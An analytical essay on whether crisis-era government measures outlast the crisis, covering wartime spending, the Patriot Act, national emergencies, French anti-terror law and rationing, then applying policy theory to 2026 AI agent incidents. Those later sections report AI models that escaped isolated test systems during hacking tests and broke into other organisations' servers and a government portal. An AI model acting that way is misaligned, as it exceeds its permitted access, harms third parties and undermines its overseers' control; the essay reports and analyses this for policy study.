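Whether British government spending stayed high after the Napoleonic Wars depends on how it is measured. According to Peacock and Wiseman's *The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income* (1961), spending rose from 11 per cent of national output in 1792 to 29 per cent in 1814, then fell to 19 per cent in 1822 and 11 per cent in 1841, so the ratchet failed by that measure. But in constant prices, spending was £17 million in 1792, £60 million in 1814 and still £48 million in 1841. Both spending and the economy had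 nearly tripled since 1792. Peacock and Wiseman add that ministers knew wars could raise spending permanently and worked to prevent it.

American federal spending also fell a long way after each major crisis, but not to where it had been.

| Crisis | Share of national output before | Peak | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | About 1.5% (1916) | More than 20% (1919) | About 3% (1927) |
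| Great Depression | 3.4% (1930) | About 11% (1934) | 9.6% (1940) |
| Second World War | 9.6% (1940) | About 43% (1944) | 11.3% (1948) |
| COVID-19 | About 21% (2019) | About 31% (2020) | About 23% (2024) |

The Depression produced the clearest ratchet effect. National output in dollars was almost the same in 1940 as in 1930, but federal spending had risen from $3.3 billion to $9.5 billion. The First World War doubled federal spending as a share of output, but more than a quarter of the 1927 budget went to interest on the debt, which came mostly from the war. After the Second World War, the share fell to within two percentage points of its 1940 level, then rose to about 20 per cent in 1953, during the Korean War. Much of the increase that people attribute to the Second World War therefore came with the Cold War.

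### The dispute over the trend

The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees with Higgs's theory and argues that most of this growth would have happened without war. His main example is Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan, another economist, found this convincing until he saw Sweden's wartime budgets. In a 2014 Econlib post, he reported that the government's share of Swedish output rose by 25 percentage points during the Second World War, compared with 35 points in the United States, so the war was a crisis for Sweden even though it didn't fight.

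Cowen replied that these figures supported his view, because Swedish spending had returned to its long-run trend after the war. Caplan answered that the trend had become steeper in the 1930s and that spending had not fallen all the way back. Higgs complained that the discussion had little to do with what he had claimed.

Much of the disagreement is about which trend to compare public spending with. Suppose spending was 10 per cent of output in 1930 and had been growing by 0.2 percentage points a year. After a war, it was 20 per cent in 1950 and 30 per cent in 1970. Extending the pre-war trend gives 14 per cent for 1950, so the ratchet is 6 points. But a straight line from 1930 to 1970 also gives 20 per cent for 1950, which suggests that there was no ratchet. The straight line is the worse test, because the 1970 figure already includes anything the war added permanently. The pre-war trend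 can mislead too, because voters might have demanded pensions and hospitals even without the war.

The long-run data still support Higgs's view that the world wars had lasting effects, but they don't show that crises caused most of the growth in government.

### Economic crises since the 1970s

Economic crises have had less consistent effects than world wars. In *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2019), Bjørnskov and Rode studied 69 countries between 1975 and 2015 and found that slumps in growth led to larger increases in government size and regulation under left-wing governments. They also found "some evidence" of ratchets, as certain crisis policies tended to become permanent whichever party governed next.

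*And Yet It Grows* (2017), an earlier version covering 68 countries, reports that the growth under left-wing governments came mainly from public consumption, transfers and subsidies. Right-wing governments tended not to reverse it when they returned to power, and cuts seemed possible only during long periods of economic growth. This fits the veto-player explanation of persistence, but it is weaker evidence than a direct count of policies would be, because some reversals may have been too small or too scattered to show up in national totals.

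Another project's results changed between versions. Bologna and Young's *Crises and Government* (2014) used data on 70 countries between 1966 and 2010 and linked banking crises to smaller government and foreign debt crises to larger government. In the journal version, *Crises and government* (2016), most effects on the size and scope of government were statistically insignificant, although inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation over ten years. A later book chapter, *Crises and government* (2018), linked currency crises to an increase in the size of government after five years and a bigger increase after ten. The safest conclusion from such varied results is that the average effect is small or depends heavily on the method.

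### The Patriot Act

Spending totals can't show what happened to particular legal powers. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a useful case because only some of its sections had sunset clauses.

Many of the Patriot Act's powers extended older ones or were ones officials had already wanted. Criminal investigators had been able to use roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, since 1986, and section 206 gave intelligence investigators a similar power. The Clinton administration had asked Congress in 2000 to apply the rules for recording dialled phone numbers to the internet, and section 216 did so. Intelligence investigators could already get court orders for four kinds of business records, such as those of hotels and car rental firms. Section 215 extended this to "any tangible things" and lowered the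 standard of evidence.

Most of the USA Patriot Act, including section 216 and new rules against money laundering, had no expiry date and remained law. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two, sections 206 and 215, kept expiry dates, as did a 2004 "lone wolf" power to monitor foreign terrorism suspects without linking them to a foreign group.

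*Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions of these powers between 2005 and 2019. Congress also narrowed section 215 during this period. At first, investigators only had to state that they wanted the records for an authorised investigation. The first long renewal required them to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant, and to get a senior FBI official's approval for requests for library and medical records.

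In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The three powers lapsed on 1 June 2015 because Congress could not agree on how to renew them. Congress restored them a day later in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection.

They lapsed again on 15 March 2020, after the House of Representatives left Washington without passing a Senate bill to extend them. The digital rights group EFF warned that the powers might return, as they had in 2015, but Congress had still not renewed them when Liu wrote a year later. According to a letter from the Department of Justice, the lapse restored the wording in force on 25 October 2001 for business records and roving wiretaps. Investigators were therefore limited again to the four kinds of business records, but could still use the newer powers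 in investigations begun before the lapse.

Of the act's 16 provisions with an original expiry date, 14 became permanent after about four years and two lapsed after more than 18. Those two were among the act's most controversial, and they lapsed as much because of a legislative deadlock as because of a decision that the threat had passed.

### National emergencies in the United States

Congress has also tried to make presidential emergencies expire. In 1973, a Senate committee found four emergencies still in effect, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared during the 1933 banking crisis, as Little recounts for the History Channel. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

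To renew a national emergency, the president only has to publish a notice and send it to Congress. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Presidents had renewed 44 of them within the previous year without later revoking them, and another three were less than a year old. The oldest of the 44 dates from November 1979, when Iranian students took American diplomats hostage.

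*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains why Congress rarely ends an emergency. The 1976 act let the two chambers do so without the president's consent, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of legislative veto was unconstitutional. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber if the president objects. Emergencies expire after a year unless renewed, but the president can renew them alone, so the expiry date does little to limit how long they last.

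Most of the lasting emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, none of whom can vote in American elections. Emergencies declared for disasters at home have ended sooner. George W. Bush revoked a limited declaration for Hurricane Katrina after eight weeks, the one for the 2009 flu pandemic expired without renewal, and Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency after three years. The declaration that followed the September 11 attacks, however, was still in force in June 2026.

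A declaration can also outlive the measure it was meant to support. In April 2025, President Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits to impose tariffs on most countries. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law he had used did not allow the tariffs. But Trump renewed the emergency for another year the next month, in a message to Congress reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). A count of declarations therefore shows how long presidents keep access to emergency powers, but not how much they use them.

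### France after the Paris attacks

France ended its state of emergency but kept versions of several emergency powers. President François Hollande declared the emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. Parliament extended it six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017, as a new anti-terrorism law took effect.

The new law let the authorities set up security zones around events, close places of worship, restrict the movements of individual suspects and search homes. The government's 2021 bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, describes these powers as inspired by the state of emergency but adapted to ordinary law. One significant change was that a judge had to authorise a search in advance, which had not been necessary during the emergency.

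According to the Assemblée nationale's *Étude d'impact* (2021), the government's assessment of that bill, Parliament limited the four powers to the end of 2020 because they were new and gave the police more authority. Parliament also required annual evaluations. When the pandemic delayed the debate on renewal, it extended the powers to July 2021. By then, Braun-Pivet, Ciotti and Gauvain (2020) had written in the main parliamentary review, *Rapport sur la mise en œuvre des articles 1er à 4*, that it was necessary to make the powers permanent.

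The National Assembly did so on 22 July 2021. According to *PJL relatif à la prévention d’actes de terrorisme et au renseignement* (2021), a note by the Conseil national des barreaux, the French bar council, the law also let the authorities close premises attached to a place of worship, and seize a computer if the occupant of a searched home refused access to its data. But it limited how long a security zone could last. Deputies voted to let restrictions on some released terrorism convicts last two years instead of one, but the Constitutional Council struck that part out.

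The sunset clause forced Parliament to review the powers, and some of the changes protected civil liberties, but the clause didn't end any of the four. Searching for the original measure can also give the wrong answer. The French emergency lasted less than two years, but much of what it allowed is now ordinary law.

### Rationing and price controls

Most wartime economic controls ended, but at very different speeds. The US government stopped rationing petrol and most foods within months of Japan's surrender in August 1945, but sugar, the last rationed food, stayed on the list until June 1947. Price controls lapsed in the summer of 1946, when President Harry Truman vetoed a renewal bill he considered too weak. Congress revived them a few weeks later, but meat producers kept their animals off the market, shoppers blamed the controls for the shortages, and Truman lifted most price controls by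 November. Consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent that year. Rent controls lasted longer, since tenants had reason to defend them.

Britain took nine years after the Second World War to end rationing. The government began rationing bread in 1946, which it had not done during the war, and continued for two years because grain was scarce. Clothes rationing ended in 1949, and meat rationing was the last to end, in July 1954. Wartime identity cards lasted until 1952. Continuing shortages of food and foreign currency caused some of this delay, so the ratchet effect does not explain all nine years.

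### COVID-19

Governments also removed nearly all the restrictions they had imposed on daily life during the pandemic. England's first lockdown began in March 2020, and its last domestic legal restrictions ended in February 2022. The United States stopped requiring foreign air travellers to be vaccinated in May 2023. Many American state governments ended up with less emergency power than before. By late 2021, more than half of the states had passed laws limiting what governors or health officials could do in a future outbreak. A crisis can therefore produce a lasting reaction against the powers that governments used in it.

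Most of the emergency spending ended too. In 2021, Congress expanded a tax credit for families with children, and monthly payments reached the families of more than 60 million children. The expansion expired at the end of the year because its supporters could not find a fiftieth vote in the Senate. A large group of beneficiaries was not enough to make the measure last. As a share of national output, federal spending was still about two percentage points higher in 2024 than in 2019, but higher interest costs explained about half of the difference, and the population was also older.

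Two sources from early in the pandemic show the risk of identifying a ratchet too soon. A post on Econlib (2020) predicted lasting growth in government but noted that, unusually, this crisis had also led to deregulation. Some of that deregulation lasted; for example, Congress repeatedly extended rules that let older Americans see doctors by video, including after the public health emergency ended. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, a study of American state regulations, found that restrictions related to COVID-19 grew by 0.41 per cent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 per cent between 2020 and 2021, mostly in Democratic states. It calls this a ratchet, but the pandemic was not over in 2021, so the figures can't show whether the restrictions lasted.

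### Agencies

Agencies created in a crisis have tended to last if they still had work to do afterwards. During the Depression, the United States set up the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration to give jobs to unemployed people. Both closed during the Second World War, when there were jobs for nearly everyone. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, still exist. It is easy to argue that banks and stock markets need supervision in good years as well as bad. The Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created two months after the September 11 attacks to screen air passengers, has lasted for similar reasons.

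Looking only at established agencies can make agencies in general seem to last longer than they do. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 US government organisations that existed in 1923, or 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. David Lewis later found that about three-fifths of the US agencies created from 1946 onwards had closed by the end of 1997. The studies cover different periods, and Kaufman started with agencies that had already survived until 1923, while Lewis included those that closed after a few years.

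### Whether sunset clauses and emergency constitutions work

British anti-terrorism laws support Blackbourn's finding that sunset clauses rarely end such measures. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. It kept renewing or replacing the act until 2000, when it passed a permanent law.

But there are exceptions. After the London bombings of 2005, Parliament raised the time that police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge from 14 days to 28, subject to yearly renewal. In January 2011, a new government let the increase lapse, and the limit returned to 14 days, still twice what it had been in 2001. The change of government probably made this easier, because the new ministers did not have to admit that they had been wrong.

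As the veto-player model implies, an expiry date seems most effective when renewal requires agreement between people who disagree. The American surveillance powers lapsed when the two chambers of Congress could not agree on terms. The French powers became permanent under a government with a secure majority, and American national emergencies need only the president's signature to be renewed.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a constitutional version of this idea in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a terrorist attack, the executive could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then continue the emergency for two months by a simple majority, and for further two-month periods by 60 per cent, then 70 per cent, and 80 per cent every time after that. At that last stage, just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency by refusing to extend it. A government could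 still turn its emergency powers into ordinary law by a normal majority, as France did, so the rule would also need to restrict that.

Written limits don't always restrain governments. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, in *Emergencies* (2022), report that about nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. They found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. This finding concerns misuse rather than how long emergencies last, but it suggests that what an emergency constitution allows matters more than whether a country has one.

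### Counting the measures that lapsed

Any list of emergency measures that people can name will overrepresent the ones that lasted, because the ones that ended are easier to forget. Almost everyone who has flown from an American airport knows about the Transportation Security Administration, but few people remember the closure of the Works Progress Administration or the end of sugar rationing.

A list of the measures now in force has the same fault. Suppose a government adopts ten emergency measures every year, of which nine last one year and one lasts thirty. After thirty years, nine short-lived and thirty long-lived measures will be in force. Long-lived measures will make up 77 per cent of that list, although 90 per cent of the measures adopted last only a year.

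*National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that the Congressional Research Service counted 30 American national emergencies in effect in February 2019 and 21 that had ended, so 59 per cent were still in effect. But many of these were recent. Of the 32 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list that were declared before 11 September 2001, presidents were still renewing only eight, or 25 per cent, in 2025 and 2026. Even this figure needs care, because some emergencies ended only when another replaced them. A 1990 declaration on chemical and biological weapons ended in 1994, when President Clinton issued a broader one on weapons of mass destruction that is still in force.

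A proper count would start with every measure that a government adopted in a crisis, including minor orders and temporary payments, and record any expiry date. Researchers would then check, after, say, one, five, ten and twenty years, whether each measure was still law, whether anyone still used or funded it, and whether the legislature had narrowed it or moved its contents into another law. They would also need to compare these measures with similar ones from quiet years. For example, if 40 per cent of crisis laws survived for twenty years, that would be unusual only if fewer ordinary laws lasted that long.

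Until someone makes such a count, any ranking is tentative. Permanent changes to the law, agencies with continuing work, and powers over foreigners or small groups of suspects seem to survive most often. Broad taxes and spending programmes often shrink but stay above their pre-crisis level. Temporary cash payments and direct controls on what most people can buy or where they can go seem to survive least often. A measure's legal form may matter as much as its subject. Congress put roving wiretaps and new rules for banks into the same act, but only the wiretap power needed repeated votes to stay in force.

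## What followed the AI agent incidents of 2026

The AI agent incidents of 2026 are a useful test of the theory because their outcome is still open, whereas scholars chose most of the earlier cases already knowing how they had ended. Between July and September, leading AI companies disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers. The next few months brought voluntary pledges, a White House task force and three major proposals in Congress, but no new federal law.

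### The window after ChatGPT

AI had opened a policy window before, without a disaster. Within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, heads of government were discussing AI. In 2023, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs.

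The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The bill's duties depended mainly on a system's purpose, an approach that suited a medical scanner better than a chatbot, which has no single purpose. Legislators had noticed this gap before the release, but ChatGPT's popularity helped them add duties for general-purpose models to the final text, which they agreed on in December 2023.

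Governments did not agree on binding international limits for the most capable models. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that committed them to very little. A 2024 Council of Europe convention binds the countries that ratify it, but it concerns human rights and democracy, and work on it began before ChatGPT came out.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A president can revoke an executive order alone, so this fits the veto-player explanation. But the American institute had no law of its own either, and it survived under a new name.

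### The incidents

The Associated Press published a list of the main disclosures, Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

| Made public | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | An AI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations during tests |
| 5 August | Meta | A model reached the internet during a test and hacked another company |
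| 18 September | Google | A model had hacked three companies in May during a test |
| 24 September | OpenAI | An agent had entered an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways |

Most of the break-ins happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack. The models should have stayed inside isolated test systems, but they reached real systems. One contractor, the start-up Irregular, ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

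The known damage was small. The Australian government said that no personal information had been accessed, and OpenAI said it had found no sign that the American sites had been compromised. People were mostly alarmed by what a more capable agent might do next. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models on 26 September and two days later halted the release of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

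The incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event only loosely. The public and the government usually learn of an oil spill at about the same time, but here the companies often knew first and had some control over when everyone else found out. Google disclosed its May hacks in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The Australian intrusion became public 98 days after it happened, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Washington therefore faced a series of announcements over two months, which may have kept the subject in the news longer than a single event would have.

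### Washington before the election

Congress was already working on AI in July. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and submit to outside audits. None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The main effort in the Senate was a set of talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, joined by John Thune, the majority leader. The talks reportedly began largely because an Anthropic researcher resigned. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, likewise dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks from their companies' products.

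The employees' warnings came about seven weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. Senators did cite the hacks, and Congress is usually away for most of August, so the delay doesn't show that the hacks had no effect. But the breach alone did not open the policy window. Politicians already had concrete examples from the hacks, and the warnings gave them a reason to think that worse was coming.

The bipartisan AI safety talks looked close to producing a bill on 10 September, when Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce one the following week. The next day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

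Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the negotiators were discussing a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Rozen noted that even if the negotiators agreed, the House was due to sit for only one more week before the midterm elections on 3 November, and the Senate for three.

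House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should not smother innovation with burdensome rules. On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but Johnson did not commit to any legislation.

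Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their 2025 bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI systems. They argued that the recent hacks had removed any doubt about what agents could do. The incidents gave them a new argument for an existing proposal, much as Kingdon's framework would predict.

Everett and Gold reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that by 16 September, Congress's window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". Republican Senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate that day to pass a narrow bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for their AI. He thought a broader bill would be impossible before the midterms and unlikely to pass in the weeks after.

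On 29 September, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) quoted Cruz as saying that he and Klobuchar did not yet agree on a bill, so a committee could not take one up until after the election. The same day, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at immediate risk.

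Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He said federal standards also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily. Warner said every senator he had spoken to, in both parties, thought Congress needed to act.

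### A voluntary accord and a task force

Also on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

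The United States and China had also agreed the week before to create a channel for handling AI incidents, although Trump said he didn't want to cooperate too much with China while the United States was ahead.

In October, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in mid-October that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents. The 120 days, counted from then, run out in mid-February 2027. The government also gained a say over new models before their release, through practice rather than a new law.

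On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on dates for the accord's main steps. Three days later, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that all six companies were to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews had January deadlines. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is still "nonbinding".

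### After the midterms

The Democrats won control of Congress and will take over in January 2027. AI companies had been preparing for this since at least early October, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said after the election that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

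Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Republican Jay Obernolte co-led the original version but has not formally joined the new one.

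The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. She and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, released an outline on 19 November and followed it with a discussion draft. Their bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. The government's power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

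### Places with laws already in force

The EU and California had already adopted laws that let them respond without passing new ones, which shows the value of legislating before an incident.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act had set that date two years earlier, but a future historian might take the powers for a response to OpenAI's first disclosure, which came twelve days before they began.

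The Commission can also ask a provider for information, such as how it contains and tests its models. An investigation of the hacks might fail because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that the hacks were exempt on these grounds. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission may be able to argue that it does not cover an agent inside another company's servers.

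SB 53, a California law from September 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a report. Most of the law's incident categories require that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody will therefore usually not have to be reported. The notification convention that followed Chernobyl has a similar weakness.

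Like California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on advanced AI that focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, argues that how California applies its law could affect policy well beyond the state.

Because a law was already in force, officials in Brussels did not have to wait for new legislation, but the law's usefulness depended on definitions that legislators had written before anyone had seen this kind of incident. The state laws were also at risk during the September talks. If Cruz and Klobuchar had agreed on the draft that Rozen described, the incidents could have led to federal rules weaker than state rules on the same risks.

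### The problem stream

The incidents put AI agents on the agenda, but people disagreed about what the problem was. Some critics of the industry blamed ordinary security lapses by the companies, which suggests that tests should be better isolated. Others saw the hacks as an early sign that people could lose control of AI, which suggests limiting its development. In mid-September, Trump denied that there was a danger of AI taking over.

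Some proposals addressed a different problem from the one in the news. Cruz said his bill with Klobuchar was about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", but none of the disclosed incidents involved either. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted national laboratories to test whether models could help with biological or nuclear weapons or with sophisticated cyberattacks. Her framework of 7 October also gave the federal government a role in testing.

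More testing would not necessarily have prevented the hacks, because most of them happened during tests. A law that required more tests without setting rules for containing the models might even lead to more break-ins. Approval before release would also have come too late in most of these cases. Warner's bill came closer to addressing the problem because it included security standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face.

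### The policy stream

In September alone, members of Congress promoted Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation programme, at least two kill-switch bills, the original FRONTIER Act and Warner's safety board, while Cruz and Klobuchar were still negotiating another bill. If Warner was right, almost all of his colleagues wanted to act, but their support was split between rival proposals. Kingdon gives this kind of split as one reason policy windows close.

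Some proposals were better prepared than others. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was a year old, while Warner's did not yet have a number when he asked the Senate to pass it. But the older bill did not get a vote either, so a finished text was not enough. The senators had not settled whether a regulator or a court should make the final decision on blocking a model, or what would happen to state laws. Better drafting alone would not have settled these questions, because they are about who has power.

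### The politics stream

Public opinion favoured regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

These figures don't show that the incidents changed many minds, because support for AI safety rules was already high before the first disclosure. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80 per cent of Americans wanted such rules even if they slowed development. The questions differ between the polls, so comparing the results can't show how much support changed.

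Wide support can also have little effect on votes. After the Sandy Hook shooting, polls found that about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on more gun sales, but in 2013 the bill to require them got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. People may support a measure in a poll and still choose their senator for other reasons. If Sanders is right about the midterms, AI may have begun to matter more in elections, which would be a larger change than a further rise of a few points in poll support.

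The main obstacles in September were the short calendar, the opposition of Johnson and Trump, and the 60-vote rule in the Senate. The new Congress removes the calendar problem, and Johnson will no longer control which bills reach the House floor. But Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Rugaber and colleagues reported that on the day Trump signed the accord, he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

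### How well the theory did

The multiple-streams framework describes the autumn of 2026 well. Everyone could see a problem and proposals existed, but the political conditions for adopting them were missing. Critics object that an analyst can always say this afterwards. But Rozen described the short calendar and the unsettled terms on 11 September, before anyone knew the talks would fail.

The absence of a major AI law is still weak evidence that no policy window opened. If Congress had a 2 per cent chance of passing such a law in an ordinary five-month period and a 10 per cent chance during a window, it would pass none 98 per cent of the time without a window and 90 per cent of the time with one. Someone who had thought a window as likely as not should therefore lower its probability only from 50 to about 48 per cent.

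It is also early. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. At the slower pace, a law following the Hugging Face disclosure would pass in December 2027.

The word "window" may also be misleading, because several chances to act overlapped. The chance to pass a law before the election ended in September, but public concern had not faded by then, and by December the main proposals were stronger than the one discussed in the Senate talks. It is hard to say how much the incidents caused this change, since new disclosures, more warnings and an election came in between. Punctuated equilibrium theory explains the first result fairly well, since the companies that already dominated the field agreed to supervise themselves.

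### What governments adopted and what they announced

Much of the response consists of promises and plans, and some of it would have happened anyway.

| Response | Status on 6 December 2026 | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed by Trump and six companies | No |
| Outside auditors | Due by 31 December | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | At work | Has not made binding rules |
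| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September | No treaty |
| Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Stalled before the election | Not law |
| Warner's safety board | Blocked on 29 September | Not law |
| MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed | Not law |

Judged by the four questions about any crisis, the incidents clearly got attention. In the United States, they led to a voluntary accord and a task force, though the employees' warnings and the coming election also contributed. Whether these measures address the problem depends partly on what the auditors may examine, especially whether they can inspect tests as well as finished products.

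Nobody can yet judge whether the accord will last. It was less than ten weeks old on 6 December, and most of its steps had not taken effect. No law backs it, so a company could stop complying without breaking the law, and a president could let it lapse without having to repeal anything.

An earlier set of pledges gives some idea of what to expect. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing of their models, and nine others joined later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies on the actions they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, though some companies may have done more than they disclosed. The new accord has firmer dates and requires an auditor, so it may do better. But if all six companies have hired auditors by 31 December, they will have kept the first of their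 promises for only three months.

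## Whether a larger AI incident would open a durable window

People who work on AI safety call an AI incident or demonstration a "warning shot" if it falls short of a global catastrophe but draws attention to a larger future danger. The incidents of 2026 did little damage and led to no new federal law, so it is unclear what a worse one would do. It might open a durable window, meaning a policy window whose main results are still in force and in use years after attention has faded. It might also lead only to hearings, or to a harmful law.

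### The case that visible harm would work

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of one leading AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the reasoning was that a company that held back its next model on its own would go out of business, so only governments could slow the race, and the executive did not expect them to act before a disaster.

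The argument assumes that the danger is too abstract for most people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts ordinary users, who find AI sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, with Anthropic employees who watch it improve all day and spend their evenings discussing whether it could destroy humanity. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

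*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that after a visible failure, campaigners no longer have to ask governments to act on a forecast, which governments are bad at. They can ask for a response to something that has happened, and pauses or mandatory oversight may become open to discussion. The post quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about the danger to write rules that address it. A disaster would provide the evidence but might not reveal enough detail to write those rules.

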